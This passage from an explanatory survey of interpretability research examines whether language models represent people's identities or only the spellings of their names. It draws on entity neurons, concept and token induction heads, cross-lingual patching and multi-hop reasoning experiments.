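The second test goes in the other direction. Yona and colleagues took a question about an entity and replaced the name with "X", as in "In what city was X born?" At the X, they set all the neurons of the relevant layer to their average values over many entities. They then changed only the neuron they had found for the missing entity:

injected value = *m* + α(*v* − *m*)

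Here *m* is the neuron's average over entities, *v* is its value for this entity, and α is the injection strength. If the neuron averages 0.5 and its value for Obama is 2, then α = 1 sets the neuron to 2 and α = 4 sets it to 6.5.

The model could answer 109 of the 262 questions when it had the real name. On those 109, injecting the right neuron restored the answer in 63.3% of cases. Two controls, one with only the average values and one with another entity's neuron, each restored it in 1.8%.

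They also scored whole entities. An entity passed if the right answer reached at least 30% of the probability it had with the real name and clearly beat both controls. Of the 131 entities left after the suppression filter, 74 passed with one neuron and 75 with the top five.

The large gap between the right neuron and a wrong one is the best evidence in the study, because it shows that the neuron's output helps determine which entity the model answers about. But the procedure also favours success in two ways. First, Yona and colleagues tried nine strengths, from 1 to 200, and kept the best one for each entity. They acknowledge that this may make the results too optimistic and recommend a fixed strength as the next step. Second, a high strength can push a neuron far beyond any value it reaches when the model reads text. In the Obama example, a strength of 200 would push it to 300.5.

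They also scored only the first token of each answer. If the birthplace was San Francisco, that token might be just "San", which also begins "San Diego". The test could therefore count a fact as recovered when a neuron had only made some related words more likely.

Even a perfect injection result would not show whether the neuron represents the person or only the spelling. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) points out that a neuron that detects the string "Eiffel Tower" may write "is in Paris" into the state as well as "is Eiffel Tower". A neuron that detects "Obama" could likewise write facts about the president, or it might only signal that the token was present and leave the 25 layers after it to look up the rest. Either kind of spelling detector would pass both the suppression test and the injection test.

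*What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* (2024) objects more generally to calling the contents of MLP blocks knowledge. It argues that these blocks store "token expression patterns", which can often be interpreted linguistically but don't correspond to well-defined facts.

### Misspellings, acronyms and other languages

Testing whether a neuron responds to a person or to a spelling requires changing how the name is written. Yona and colleagues repeated the search on variants of three names. Most misspellings and rephrasings of "Barack Obama" led to the same neuron as the usual form. "FBI" and the agency's full name both led to neuron 11955 in layer 2, and the name of Paris in several languages and scripts led to neuron 231 in layer 1. The researchers conclude that the neurons encode an entity's identity rather than token patterns.

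This is a broad conclusion to draw from three examples, only one of which is a person. The Obama example is also the least demanding test, because "President Obama" and "Barrack Obama" end in the same token as the usual name, and a detector for that token would respond to all three names. Changes to the surname are more informative, but they don't test an alias like "Samuel Clemens" for Mark Twain.

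Neurons tied to a word can also tolerate some variation in how it is written. In *Neurons in Large Language Models*, Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023) looked for token detectors in Meta's older, open OPT models. A neuron counted as a token detector if at most five tokens accounted for at least 95% of its activity and it was active at least 95% of the time those tokens appeared. The largest model, with 66 billion parameters, had 5,351 of them, all in the first half of its layers.

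Most of these detectors responded to several forms of one word. A neuron in layer 5 responded to "weather" with and without a capital letter or a preceding space, and one in layer 10 responded to "he", "him" and "himself". Voita and colleagues found similar detectors for sequences of two and three tokens. An early neuron that responds to many written forms of "Obama" would therefore not be unusual, and the model could have one without representing the man.

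The same neurons may help explain why the spelling becomes hard to read from the state. Over 80% of the token detectors add a vector that points away from the tokens they detect. So a neuron can depend on a spelling and also help remove it from the state, as we would expect from the token-erasure results for names.

The Paris result is harder to explain by spelling, because the name has no letters in common across some of the scripts. The vectors that the model assigns to tokens before the first layer may explain it. *Hyperpolyglot LLMs* (2023) found that in mT5-XL, a multilingual model from Google, the nearest neighbours of a token's starting vector were often direct translations of the token. The 50 nearest neighbours came from 7.6 Unicode categories on average, compared with 1.6 in XLM-R-XL, where neighbours were mostly similar words in the same language.

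If Qwen's starting vectors resemble those of mT5-XL, then the words for Paris in different scripts already have similar vectors when they reach layer 1, and one neuron could respond to all of them. The neuron would still be responding to more than spelling, since the model would have learned that the words are translations. But this would work best for names that are a single token in each script. A person's full name usually takes several tokens and has no starting vector of its own, so finding such a neuron for Paris doesn't imply that one responds to both "Mark Twain" and "Марк Твен". The next section describes more direct experiments with translation.

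### Weaker results in other models

The neurons survive further training of the same model. In the instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-7B, 190 of the 200 entities kept the same top neuron and 123 passed the suppression filter. Qwen3-8B also has its candidates mostly in early layers, but only 42 entities passed both causal tests, and suppressing the Obama neuron gave noisier results. Other model families did much worse:

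| Model | Entities that passed the suppression filter (of 200) | Of these, passed injection with five neurons | Variants that led to the same top neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-7B | 37 | 23 | 30% |
| OpenLLaMA-7B | 33 | 12 | 30% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 40 | 5 | 50% |
| Mistral-7B | 40 | 5 | 40% |

In Llama-3.1-8B, half of the name variants still led to the same neuron, but injection almost never worked. OLMo-7B had the opposite pattern. A neuron can evidently respond to several forms of a name without being enough to make the model recall the entity, so tests with variants can't replace causal tests.

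These failures are only weak evidence against the identity account, because a model could represent a person across many neurons. Llama and Mistral models did well when Sakata and colleagues clustered mentions by entity. Some of the features that Anthropic found in Claude 3 Sonnet, which can each involve many neurons, are for famous people. The results in the table show only that these models usually don't represent a person in a single neuron.

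### Names that end in the same word

The appendix to *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico* lists the top neuron for each of the 200 entities, so we can check the rival explanation that these neurons detect the last word of a name. Four pairs of entities in the list have names that end in the same word, and another pair consists of two names for the same person that end in different words.

| Pair | Top neurons in Qwen2.5-7B | Predicted by a detector of the last word | Predicted by the identity account |
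|---|---|---|---|
| Helen of Troy, Troy | Same (layer 2, number 17460) | Same | Different |
| Atlético de Madrid, Madrid | Same (layer 2, number 10473) | Same | Different |
| Empire of Japan, Japan | Same (layer 1, number 7726) | Same | Arguably the same |
| New Mexico, Mexico | Different (layers 4 and 1) | Same | Different |
| Jesus, Jesus in Islam | Different (both in layer 1) | Different | Arguably the same |

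The hypothesis that the neurons detect the last word gives the right prediction for four of the five pairs. The hypothesis that they detect identity is clearly right only for New Mexico, and also for Japan if the empire and the modern country count as the same entity. No other two entities in the list share a neuron.

In Qwen, the associated pairs that share a neuron are the ones whose names end alike, such as Helen of Troy and Troy, or Atlético Madrid and Madrid. Tokyo and Japan have separate neurons, and so do Rome and Italy, which suggests that association alone does not explain the sharing. In humans, the cell that responded to Oprah Winfrey also responded weakly to Whoopi Goldberg, and *Single Neuron Coding of Identity in the Human Hippocampal Formation* puts the chance that a neuron for one person also responds to a closely associated one at about 4%.

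Atlético and Madrid both passed the suppression filter, so suppressing the neuron they share must have removed facts about both the football club and the city. The loss looked selective in each case because the filter did not test whether facts about the other entity were lost too.

*Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* warns against naming a feature after the examples that activate it most strongly, and notes that the "Golden Gate Bridge" feature is usually active on text unrelated to the bridge. Someone who had searched only for Helen might well have called neuron 17460 the Helen of Troy neuron.

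Results for people's names also look somewhat like word detection. One-word names passed the suppression filter more often (11 of 16) than longer ones (15 of 32). "Paul", "Peter", "David" and "Francis" all passed, although none of these names identifies one person without more context. The neurons for longer names are in layer 2.1 on average, the same as for one-word names, even though the model has to combine several tokens before it can tell Will Smith from other Smiths.

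The results for New Mexico, the FBI and Paris show that detecting a fixed last token can't be the whole explanation. "FBI" and "Federal Bureau of Investigation" end in different tokens, and so do the names of Paris in different scripts. Many of these neurons may respond to the meaning of a name's last word, however it is written. That would account for most of the evidence, including the translations of "Paris", the misspellings of "Obama" and Helen of Troy's neuron, but not for New Mexico or the FBI, for which at least some neurons must depend on a combination of words.

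For people, this does little to decide between the name-unit and identity accounts, because a neuron for "Obama" that tolerates misspellings is consistent with both. To support the identity account, the search would have to find the same neuron for two names of one person that end in unrelated words. Suppressing that neuron would also have to stop the model from recalling facts about the person under both names, without affecting its recall of facts about other people with the same surname.

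### Recognising a name without knowing who it is

Suppression could also make a model lose facts about Obama for a simpler reason, if it made his name look unfamiliar. People can recognise a name without having any idea whose it is, and models have a similar signal. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2025), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, isolated one in Gemma 2 2B, an open Google model with 26 layers, using sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that approximates a hidden state as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set:

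state ≈ *a*₁*d*₁ + *a*₂*d*₂ + … + constant

Each *d* is a direction, and each *a* is its activation, which is zero for most directions on any given token. The researchers counted an entity as known if the model got at least two facts about it right and as unknown if it got them all wrong. For each direction, they then calculated a separation score at the last name token:

separation = (share of known entities on which it is active) − (share of unknown entities on which it is active)

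They looked for directions that scored high for basketball players, films, cities and songs alike. The scores rose through the early layers and levelled off around layer 9. The best "known" direction was active on LeBron James, San Francisco and the Beatles song "Yellow Submarine". The best "unknown" direction was active on an invented player, Wilson Brown, and an invented song, "Turquoise Submarine".

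When the researchers strengthened the unknown direction in the chat version of Gemma 2 2B, the model refused to answer nearly 100% of questions about unknown entities and also declined to say where LeBron James was born. Strengthening the known direction had a weaker effect overall, but it led the model to describe Wilson Brown as a professional baseball player born on August 1, 1994.

A direction that is active on both LeBron James and San Francisco can't represent who LeBron James is, but it can control whether the model uses its stored facts about him. Ferrando and colleagues found that strengthening the direction for unknown entities at a name reduced later heads' attention to that name, including the heads that normally carry facts to the end of the prompt. An intervention that made the model treat "Obama" as an unfamiliar name could therefore block many facts about him at once, much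 as suppressing his neuron did in Qwen.

A small spelling error can evidently prevent a model from recognizing even a very famous name. "Michael Jordan" activated the known direction, but "Michael Joordan" activated the unknown one. In Qwen, by contrast, variants of Obama's name led to the same neuron. A direct comparison would need the same model and the same kind of error.

A name spelled correctly in another language can preserve the recognition signal even when the model gets the facts wrong. The forum post *entity recognition feature steering in gemma 2 2b* reports known-entity features in layers 4 to 10 that are shared across three languages. In Arabic, the model confidently placed the Eiffel Tower in Dubai, but steering the recognition features still worked.

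The gap between familiarity and knowledge is widest in small models. *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (Brzezinka, 2026) tested four Polish models on athletes, writers, musicians and cities, with 42 famous, 42 obscure and 42 invented names of each kind. Probes separated famous from invented names almost perfectly even in the smallest model, which has 1.5 billion parameters. But that model gave entirely correct answers in all five attempts for none of the 42 famous athletes. The models with 4.5, 7 and 11 billion parameters did so for 2, 10 and 19 of them.

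That criterion is a strict test of whether a model knows who someone is, because the small models often identified the person correctly and then added an invented title or medal. Under a more lenient criterion, which required the right person and sport but allowed omissions, the four models succeeded for 6, 16, 24 and 33 athletes. The smallest model still failed for most of the athletes whose names a probe could distinguish from invented names.

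Asking a model whether it knows a person isn't a reliable check. In *When the Text Is Silent* (2026), Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna said they recognised a specific individual for 14 to 20% of invented names.

The injection test makes it unlikely that familiarity explains all of Yona and colleagues' results. A general signal that "X" is someone well known would not determine whether the model gave Obama's birthplace or Trump's, and injecting another entity's neuron almost never produced the right answer. Where injection succeeded, the neuron must have carried something specific to that entity or its name. For the 56 of 131 entities that passed only the suppression test, the neuron may have affected only whether the model treated the name as familiar.

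## Copying by meaning and copying by token

When a model repeats a name from earlier in the text, attention has to carry the name from its old position to the new one. Each attention block has several heads, which run in parallel and can attend to different positions. Llama-2-7b has 32 heads in each of its 32 layers. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* divides the heads that copy text into those that copy one token at a time and those that copy a whole word or name. If this division is right, the model holds the spelling and the meaning of a word at the same time and copies them with different heads.

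The distinction between copying by meaning and copying by token comes from research on reading. People can sound out a word piece by piece or recognise it whole. In 1966, Marshall and Newcombe described a patient who could no longer sound out words after a brain injury and read "canary" as "parrot". The patient still knew what kind of thing the word named, but not which one.

### Finding the two kinds of head

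Researchers already knew about heads of the first kind, which they call token induction heads. Suppose a text contains "waxwing", which the model receives as "w", "ax" and "wing", and "w" then appears again. A token induction head attends to the earlier "ax" and makes it a more likely continuation. To find heads that copy whole units, or concept induction heads, the dual-route researchers used 1,024 subjects from CounterFact, a set of factual statements such as "Paul Chambers plays bass". If we treat "Paul Chambers" as two tokens, the test of a single head goes like this:

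1. Clean run: the prompt contains some random tokens followed by "Paul Chambers". After a line break come the same random tokens and then "Paul". The model can continue with "Chambers" by copying.
2. Corrupted run: the second half is the same, but other random tokens replace the whole first half, so there is no name to copy.
3. Patched run: the researchers repeat the corrupted run, but at the last random token, just before the final "Paul", they replace the head's output with its output from the clean run.
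4. Measurement: they note how much likelier "Chambers" has become as the token after "Paul".

A head's concept score is the average gain over all the subjects:

concept score = average of [*P*(second token of the name, patched) − *P*(second token of the name, corrupted)]

The token score comes from the same procedure with random tokens in place of the name, and it measures the first of them:

token score = average of [*P*(first random token, patched) − *P*(first random token, corrupted)]

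The concept score uses the second token of the name because either kind of head could raise the probability of the first. At the patched position the next token is "Paul", and a head that copies one token at a time would not be expected to make "Chambers" more likely too. A head might also copy arbitrary lists of tokens, so the researchers measured the gain for the second random token. Some heads raised its probability, but the largest effects were at most a third as large as those for names.

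A high concept score still doesn't show what information the head carries. Anything that narrows down which Paul the text mentioned will make "Chambers" more likely after "Paul", whether it is the written name, the man's identity or only an association with jazz. The effects are also tiny. The best head in Llama-2-7b, in layer 14, raised the probability by an average of 0.0011, about ten times as much as the next best. The scores are useful for ranking the heads, but we need other evidence to say what the heads do.

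Some of that evidence comes from where the heads attend. When Llama-2-7b is about to copy "windowpane" ("window", "p", "ane"), its token heads attend to "window", the next token to copy. Its concept heads attend to "ane", the end of the word, where the model should have the whole word available. Across the model's heads, the token score correlated with attention to the next token (0.63), and the concept score correlated with attention to the last token of the coming name (0.44). A few heads did both.

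The best concept heads were mostly in layers somewhat before the middle of the network. Token heads were more scattered and more often in late layers. In all four models tested (Llama-2-7b, Llama-3-8b, OLMo-2-7b and Pythia-6.9b), concept and token scores were either uncorrelated or negatively correlated, so a head that is good at one kind of copying is usually not good at the other.

### Disabling one kind of head at a time

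If the two groups do different jobs, disabling one should leave the other's job intact. The researchers gave each model a numbered list of ten words, followed by a second list with the last entry missing. The second list might contain English translations of the first, synonyms, antonyms or exact copies. They then disabled the highest-ranked heads of one kind by replacing their outputs with their averages over 1,024 ordinary documents. The results for Llama-2-7b, over 1,024 prompts per task, were:

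| Task | Without concept heads | Without token heads |
|---|---|---|
| Translation, synonyms, antonyms | Accuracy drops | Largely intact |
| Copying nonsense (random tokens) | Largely intact | Fails |
| Copying English words | Largely intact | Largely intact |

Psychologists call the pattern in the first two rows a double dissociation. It rules out the simplest alternative explanation, that one task is harder and any damage would affect it first. The third row is also consistent with there being two kinds of head, because either kind can copy an ordinary English word.

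The separation was less clean in other models. Disabling concept heads in OLMo-2-7b also hurt the copying of nonsense, and disabling token heads in Pythia-6.9b also hurt translation. The researchers have no firm explanation for Pythia, but it was trained on far fewer tokens (0.3 trillion, against at least 2 trillion for the others), so the two routes may not have fully separated. In OLMo, some of the best concept heads had high token scores earlier in training, which suggests they developed from token heads. Even in Llama-2-7b, the split was weaker for single-token words.

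A model without its best 32 token heads can still copy the meaning of a text, but it paraphrases instead of reproducing the exact tokens. Given a sentence about a poet's lines, Llama-2-7b changed "in many cases" to "many times" and moved a phrase. Given a short computer program, Llama-3-8b replaced a loop with a more compact expression that does the same thing.

One of the changes involves a phrase about a person. Both Llama-2-7b and OLMo-2-7b changed "my poet's fiery orb", at the end of the original sentence, to "his fiery orb". The new phrase refers to the same man in different words, as we would expect if the concept heads carried the referent. But "his" also appeared earlier in the sentence, so the models could have copied it without representing whom it referred to.

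*Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* (2026) reports a compatible result from observing where certain heads copy from. It compared those places with the ones simple string matching would pick. When the two differed and the heads were right, the place they copied from usually had no preceding token in common with the current position, so the heads must have found it by its content.

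### Patching between translation prompts

A head that carries meaning should carry the same thing for "niño" as for "child". Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024) had already tested this idea on whole hidden states in *Separating Tongue from Thought*. Each prompt contained five example translations and then a sixth word to translate. In one experiment, the source prompt had a word such as "book" to translate from German into Italian, and the target prompt had a different word, such as "lemon", to translate from French into Chinese. They copied the hidden state at the last token of the source prompt into the same layer of the target run.

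In Llama 2 7B, patches in layers 0 to 11 did not change the answer, which was the Chinese for "lemon". Patches from layer 12 to about layer 16 changed it to "limone", the Italian for "lemon", and patches in later layers changed it to "libro", the Italian for "book". The patches that produced "limone" changed the language but not the concept, so the state at the end of the prompt contains the output language several layers before it contains the concept.

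Dumas and colleagues considered two explanations. The model could represent the concept separately from the language, so that

state = concept part + language part

or each concept could be tied to a language, with "Buch" and "libro" as different items and a separate route for translating between each pair of languages. These options resemble the identity and name-unit accounts, with translations in place of aliases.

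To distinguish them, the researchers patched at the last token of the word to be translated, the equivalent of the last name token. They replaced the state there at one layer and at all later layers. Patches that started anywhere from layer 0 to layer 15 produced the source word in the target language, here the Chinese for "book". Later ones failed because by then the end of the prompt had stopped drawing on that word. Both explanations allow this result, so they repeated the patch with an average of the states from five prompts, each with a different input language. If concept and language are separate, then

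average state = concept part + average of the language parts

and the concept survives. If they are tied together, the average should be a confusing mixture. In fact the average worked better than a single state. Averaging over different prompts in the same pair of languages brought no such gain. The pattern held in other models, including Llama 2 70B and Aya 23 8B, and Llama 2 7B could also write a good definition of a word from its averaged state.

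The result supports a shared concept, but it doesn't exclude language-specific ones. If "Buch", "libro" and the others had separate representations that each made the Chinese word for "book" more likely, their average would do so too, perhaps more reliably than any one of them. Averaging the states for "Mark Twain" and "Samuel Clemens" would raise the same problem, because two unconnected representations that both lead the model to answer "Florida, Missouri" might still do so when averaged.

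*When Meanings Meet* (Körner, Müller-Eberstein and colleagues, 2026) gives another reason for caution. The researchers applied activation patching to the multilingual model EuroLLM at successive stages of its training. Shared concepts appeared early and continued to improve. But when the researchers checked the outputs by hand, they found that some apparent gains in translation were changes in behaviour, such as choosing a different sense of an ambiguous word. Averaging over languages could produce apparent gains in the same way. The English word "bank" may mean a river's edge or a financial business, but Spanish has a separate word for each, so an average that includes Spanish would favour one sense.

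### Changing the word but not the language

When Dumas and colleagues patched the whole state at the end of the prompt, they never got the source word in the target language, because any patch late enough to change the word also changed the language. The dual-route researchers got this combination at the same position by patching only the outputs of the top 80 concept heads. They took these outputs from a Spanish–Italian prompt and put them into a Japanese–Chinese prompt, repeating the patch for each token the model wrote. When the Spanish word was "niño", Llama-2-7b wrote the Chinese for "child". Feucht (2026), in *Concept Heads for Vector Arithmetic*, reports that the model wrote the patched word almost 40% of the time, close to its normal accuracy at translating from Japanese into Chinese.

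Function-vector heads had the opposite effect. These heads help a model apply the task shown in the prompt, such as giving antonyms, and their outputs can trigger the same task in a new prompt. When the researchers patched these heads from a French–English prompt into a German–Russian one, the model still translated the German word, but into English instead of Russian.

| What the experimenters copied at the end of the prompt | Word | Language |
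|---|---|---|
| Whole state, layers 0–11 | Target prompt's | Target prompt's |
| Whole state, layers 12–16 | Target prompt's | Source prompt's |
| Whole state, layers 17–31 | Source prompt's | Source prompt's |
| Outputs of the top 80 concept heads | Source prompt's | Target prompt's |
| Outputs of function-vector heads | Target prompt's | Source prompt's, for some languages |

The last row is qualified because patching function-vector heads did not change the language for Spanish–Italian and Japanese–Chinese prompts. Concept heads worked least well on the languages where function-vector heads worked best. The two sets of heads also overlap, and in each of the two Llama models the same head ranks first in both sets.

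Even so, the fourth row is good evidence against a name-unit account of ordinary words. The target prompt contained no Spanish, yet the patch from "niño" led to the Chinese word. We would not expect a unit tied to the Spanish spelling to have that effect.

### The same method on facts

Translation prompts require only a word as the answer. In *How Do Multilingual Language Models Remember Facts?*, Fierro, Foroutan and colleagues (2024) patched between prompts that require facts about named things. The source prompt was always in English, and the target prompts were in several languages, including Russian and Arabic.

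In two multilingual models, XGLM and EuroLLM, the state at the end of the prompt first contained the relation that the prompt asked about. Copying it from "France's capital is" into a Spanish prompt about France's official language could make the model give the capital, in Spanish. In somewhat later layers, the state also contained the output language. Copying this later state into a Spanish prompt about Germany's capital made the model give Germany's capital in English, because it applied the copied relation and language to the country in the Spanish prompt. The state contained the answer itself only in layers after that.

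In both studies, the language arrives before the content of the answer. Dumas and colleagues describe the other study's order as the opposite of theirs because the relation arrives before the language. But the relation is part of the question, so the two results are more similar than that description suggests.

Fierro and colleagues conclude that the model's representation of the subject is largely independent of language, because a request formed in English works on a subject named in another language. This goes a little beyond the evidence, because one request would also work on both "Germany" and "Германия" if they were separate units that stored their capital in the same format. The dataset has templates for facts about people, such as where someone was born, but the main results combine people with other kinds of subjects.

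### A lens for meaning and a lens for spelling

The two kinds of head also offer a way to separate meaning from spelling within a single hidden state. A head first determines where to attend and then copies something from there. Two weight matrices control what it copies: a value matrix *V* reads from the state, and an output matrix *O* writes the result to the new position. *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces* adds up these products for the top 80 concept heads of Llama-2-7b:

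meaning lens = Σ *O*(head) *V*(head)

Multiplying a state by this matrix gives roughly what the concept heads would copy if they all attended to that state. The same sum over the top 80 token heads gives a spelling lens.

To test the lenses, the researchers ran the model on each word after a fixed phrase, such as "She travelled to", and took the state at the word's last token. They transformed these states with a lens, then added and subtracted them. For Athens − Greece + China, the answer counted as correct if the nearest state among all the words in the task was the one for Beijing. The meaning lens reached 80%, compared with 47% for the untransformed states. On capital cities, it did about as well as the model itself did when given five examples. The spelling lens was better at analogies about written form, such as coding − code + dance = dancing. Either lens could turn a singular noun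 into a plural, which changes both meaning and spelling, but only the spelling lens could do this for verbs.

Each lens strengthens some directions of the state and weakens others, rather than strictly keeping some and removing the rest, as the name "subspace" suggests. One head can copy at most 128 of the state's 4,096 dimensions, but 80 heads together can cover all of them, and the researchers found that both lenses do. Keeping only the 256 strongest directions worked about as well as keeping them all, so these analogies don't need the full state. But the results don't show that meaning and spelling occupy entirely separate directions.

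The meaning lens may also distinguish between the meanings of a word that has several. The project page for *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* shows the lens applied to "cardinals" in three contexts. When the result is converted into words, they concern sports, Catholicism or birds, depending on the context. A word with several meanings is like a name shared by several people, but the lens could be picking up the topic of the sentence rather than the sense of the word.

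Analogies are a poor test of whether a state represents one individual. The appendix to *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces* includes tasks that match people to their sport, instrument or occupation. But Kevin Durant and Michael Jordan both played basketball, and if

Durant − basketball = Jordan − basketball

held exactly, the two men would have the same vector. The better such analogies work, the less the transformed states can distinguish people in the same field. High accuracy here would fit the attribute-bundle variant at least as well as the identity account.

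The copying result in *Beyond Language* (Yuan and Su, 2026) is weaker evidence for a meaning subspace than it looks. Yuan and Su expressed 18 reasoning concepts in several forms, including English prose, Chinese prose and computer code, and found ten directions that mainly separate the concepts. When they copied only those directions from one form of a concept to another, the model kept 90 to 96% of its ten most likely next tokens, compared with 44 to 56% when they copied the whole state. But a patch that did nothing would score 100%, and changing ten dimensions out of thousands is much closer to doing nothing than changing all of them. Copying Samuel Clemens's state into a prompt about Mark Twain raises the same difficulty. Removing the ten directions disrupted the output, which is better evidence that the model uses them.

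A component can also be stable without the model relying on it. In *Causality ≠ Invariance*, Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026) searched for heads that represent a task the same way whether the question is open-ended or multiple-choice. These heads were largely different from the ones that drive the model's performance. The dual-route study avoids this problem because it ranked heads by their effect on the output, then tested the highest-ranked ones by disabling and patching them.

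### Turning meaning back into tokens

The model outputs a score for each possible next token, so to write "cardinals" it must first produce "card" and then "inals". The last layers at the end of the prompt therefore have to convert meaning back into tokens, and several of these results suggest that they do. In the translation experiments, patching late layers carried over the finished Italian word. Token heads are more common in late layers. Yuan and Su found that neurons specific to one form of expression dominate the early and late layers, while neurons shared between forms are most common in the middle.

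Fierro and colleagues looked at which part of the model produces the answer token. In English, attention mainly produced it, as in earlier studies. In most other languages, MLP blocks at the end of the prompt often produced it when attention had not already done so. This may be because attention delivers an answer that is not yet in the right language and the MLP blocks convert it, but the experiment doesn't test this.

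The conversion can also fail. *The Translation Barrier Hypothesis* (2025) divides a model's work in other languages into solving the task and then translating the solution. It measures how many errors come from translation by checking whether an intermediate layer already had a correct answer. A model could similarly identify the right person and still write the wrong name.

At the answer position, the last layers should become more specific to a spelling, even though later states are usually expected to be more abstract. If one prompt leads the model to write "Mark Twain" and another leads it to write "Samuel Clemens", the final states must differ even if the model represents both names as the same man, because one state has to favour "Mark" and the other "Samuel". That difference is therefore not evidence against the identity account, just as a match between two "Florida" states is not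 evidence for it.

### From ordinary words to people

CounterFact includes many people, so the concept heads do copy people's names. But in that experiment the model only had to reproduce a name in the spelling it had already read, and a fused unit tied to the spelling would be enough for that. The experiments that changed the written form used words like "child", "book" and "boat". Dumas and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only very simple concepts.

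Translating people's names would not show whether a model represents identity apart from spelling. "Марк Твен" spells out "Mark Twain" by sound, so a model could get from one to the other without knowing who he was. Translation also would not turn "Samuel Clemens" into "Mark Twain". Synonyms are a closer parallel to two names for one person, and disabling concept heads did hurt performance on the synonym task. But synonyms need only be close in meaning, and the scoring in these studies allows for that. Dumas and colleagues accept "commerce", "magasin" and "boutique" as French for "shop". A substitute for a person's name must refer to the same person. If concept heads led a model to replace Mark Twain with another American humorist, the error would be like that of the patient who read "canary" as "parrot".

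The closest experiment about people comes from *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (2026), which tested whether models use the pronoun a text gives for someone referred to by occupation when the text also contains a distracting pronoun. Disabling a small set of concept heads caused large and consistent drops in accuracy. These heads evidently help connect a person in the text with the right pronoun, but an occupation and a pronoun don't identify a particular person.

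The published paraphrases contain no personal names. An extension could disable the token heads and ask the model to copy sentences about Samuel Clemens. If it often wrote "Mark Twain" instead, but did not similarly swap the names of different writers, the concept heads would be carrying more than a written name. A later section uses the two lenses in a patching test on people.

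## Identifying someone from a description that never gives the name

The prompt "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is" contains no part of the name Stevie Wonder. To work out the answer (Lula), a model has to go from the song to its singer, and then from the singer to his mother. Researchers call these steps hops. If the hidden state at the end of "the singer of 'Superstition'" represents Wonder, the model can't have copied the spelling of his name from the prompt, but it could have recalled that spelling from its training. On the name-unit account, the description might just bring up the stored unit "Stevie Wonder".

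### Two-hop questions

Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, tested Llama 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters on 45,595 two-hop prompts, many of them about people. They took the state at the last token of the description, applied the logit lens, and recorded

recall score(*l*) = log of the probability that the state after layer *l* gives to the first token of the name

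They then changed the description so that it no longer referred to Wonder, and checked whether the score for "Stevie" fell. Chance is 50%. Replacing the song with "Thriller" lowered the score in 71% of cases at the best layer of the 7B model and 78% in the 70B model. Replacing "the singer of" with something like "a plagiarist of" lowered it in 63% and 76% of cases, respectively. The second change is more informative because it keeps the song title. A model that had only learned that "Superstition" and "Stevie" occur together would give "Stevie" the same score with either phrase.

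The recall score can also reflect a prediction of the next word. At the last layer, it is exactly the probability that the text continues with "Stevie", and writers often follow "the singer of 'Superstition'" with his name. In the 7B model, changing the song had the largest effect at this last layer, while the effect of changing the relation peaked earlier, at layer 20.

To test the second hop, Yang and colleagues nudged the state in the direction that raises the score for "Stevie" fastest. In the 7B model, this moved the answer towards the model's own answer to "The mother of Stevie Wonder is" in up to 64% of cases, again with chance at 50%. The larger models did about as well (65% and 61%), although they had improved at the first hop. Even a clear success would not establish that the state already represented the man, because a name token defines the direction of the nudge. It would show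 only that pushing the state towards the name changes the answer.

### Where the unnamed person appears

In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) used Patchscopes, which can recover a full name and a description. In their example prompt, "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", the description refers to John Lennon and the answer is Yoko Ono. They examined the model's states at "Imagine", where the description ends, and at "is", where the prompt ends.

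The researchers began with 82,020 two-hop questions, such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", and removed those that a model could answer by a shortcut. They dropped this example if the model gave "Yoko Ono" after "The spouse of the performer is" or "The spouse of Imagine is". From the remaining questions, they built two sets for each model. One contained questions that the model answered correctly and whose intermediate answer, here John Lennon, it could also give when asked directly. The other contained questions that the model got wrong even though it answered each hop correctly on its own. Each set had between 172 and 656 questions.

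The researchers copied each state into every layer of the Patchscopes prompt and sampled three descriptions each time. They counted the entity as present at a source layer if any of these descriptions identified the right entity. The table shows how often this happened for correctly answered questions, and the average layer where it first happened.

| Model (number of layers) | Unnamed entity, at the end of its description | Answer, at the end of the prompt |
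|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B (32) | 56%, layer 8.9 | 73%, layer 16.2 |
| Llama 2 13B (40) | 49%, layer 7.7 | 71%, layer 16.9 |
| Llama 3 8B (32) | 46%, layer 8.9 | 74%, layer 13.5 |
| Llama 3 70B (80) | 63%, layer 27.1 | 86%, layer 30.7 |
| Pythia 6.9B (32) | 75%, layer 5.4 | 80%, layer 14.1 |
| Pythia 12B (36) | 73%, layer 5.0 | 77%, layer 13.5 |

The unnamed entity appears before the answer in every model. It also appears at the end of the prompt in 25 to 75% of cases, but in later layers than at the end of the description, which suggests that attention carries it from the description to the end of the prompt. Experiments that combined blocking that attention with two ways of reading the states gave evidence of this transfer in 71 to 97% of cases.

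The model often identified the entity even when it then answered incorrectly (41 to 78% of cases). Biran and colleagues report that the entity generally appeared later in these failures than in successes. Their averages show this for four of the six models, but the reverse for Llama 2 13B and Pythia 6.9B.

These results combine people with other kinds of entity. They also lack a control like the one with "a plagiarist of". If early layers add related words to the state of the song title "Imagine", a Patchscope might produce "John Lennon" from the title alone. The shortcut filter doesn't rule this out, because it checks only whether the model answers "Yoko Ono" without "the performer of", not whether the Patchscope produces "John Lennon" without it.

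Some of the successful readings at "Imagine" came from early layers, where Lennon's name was not yet among the top tokens under the logit lens. The others came from late layers and worked almost only when the researchers copied the state in after the final layer of the target run, which is roughly the same as applying the logit lens. By then, the model may only be predicting that Lennon's name comes next, so the early readings are better evidence that it has identified the performer.

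### Back-patching

Biran and colleagues suspected that a model that knows both facts sometimes fails to combine them because it identifies Lennon too late, when the remaining layers lack the knowledge needed to find his wife. To test this, they took a question the model had got wrong and saved the hidden state at one position after a late layer. They then reran the same prompt and inserted the saved state at the same position in an earlier layer. This method, which they call back-patching, gives the model more layers to process what it had already computed, without adding outside information.

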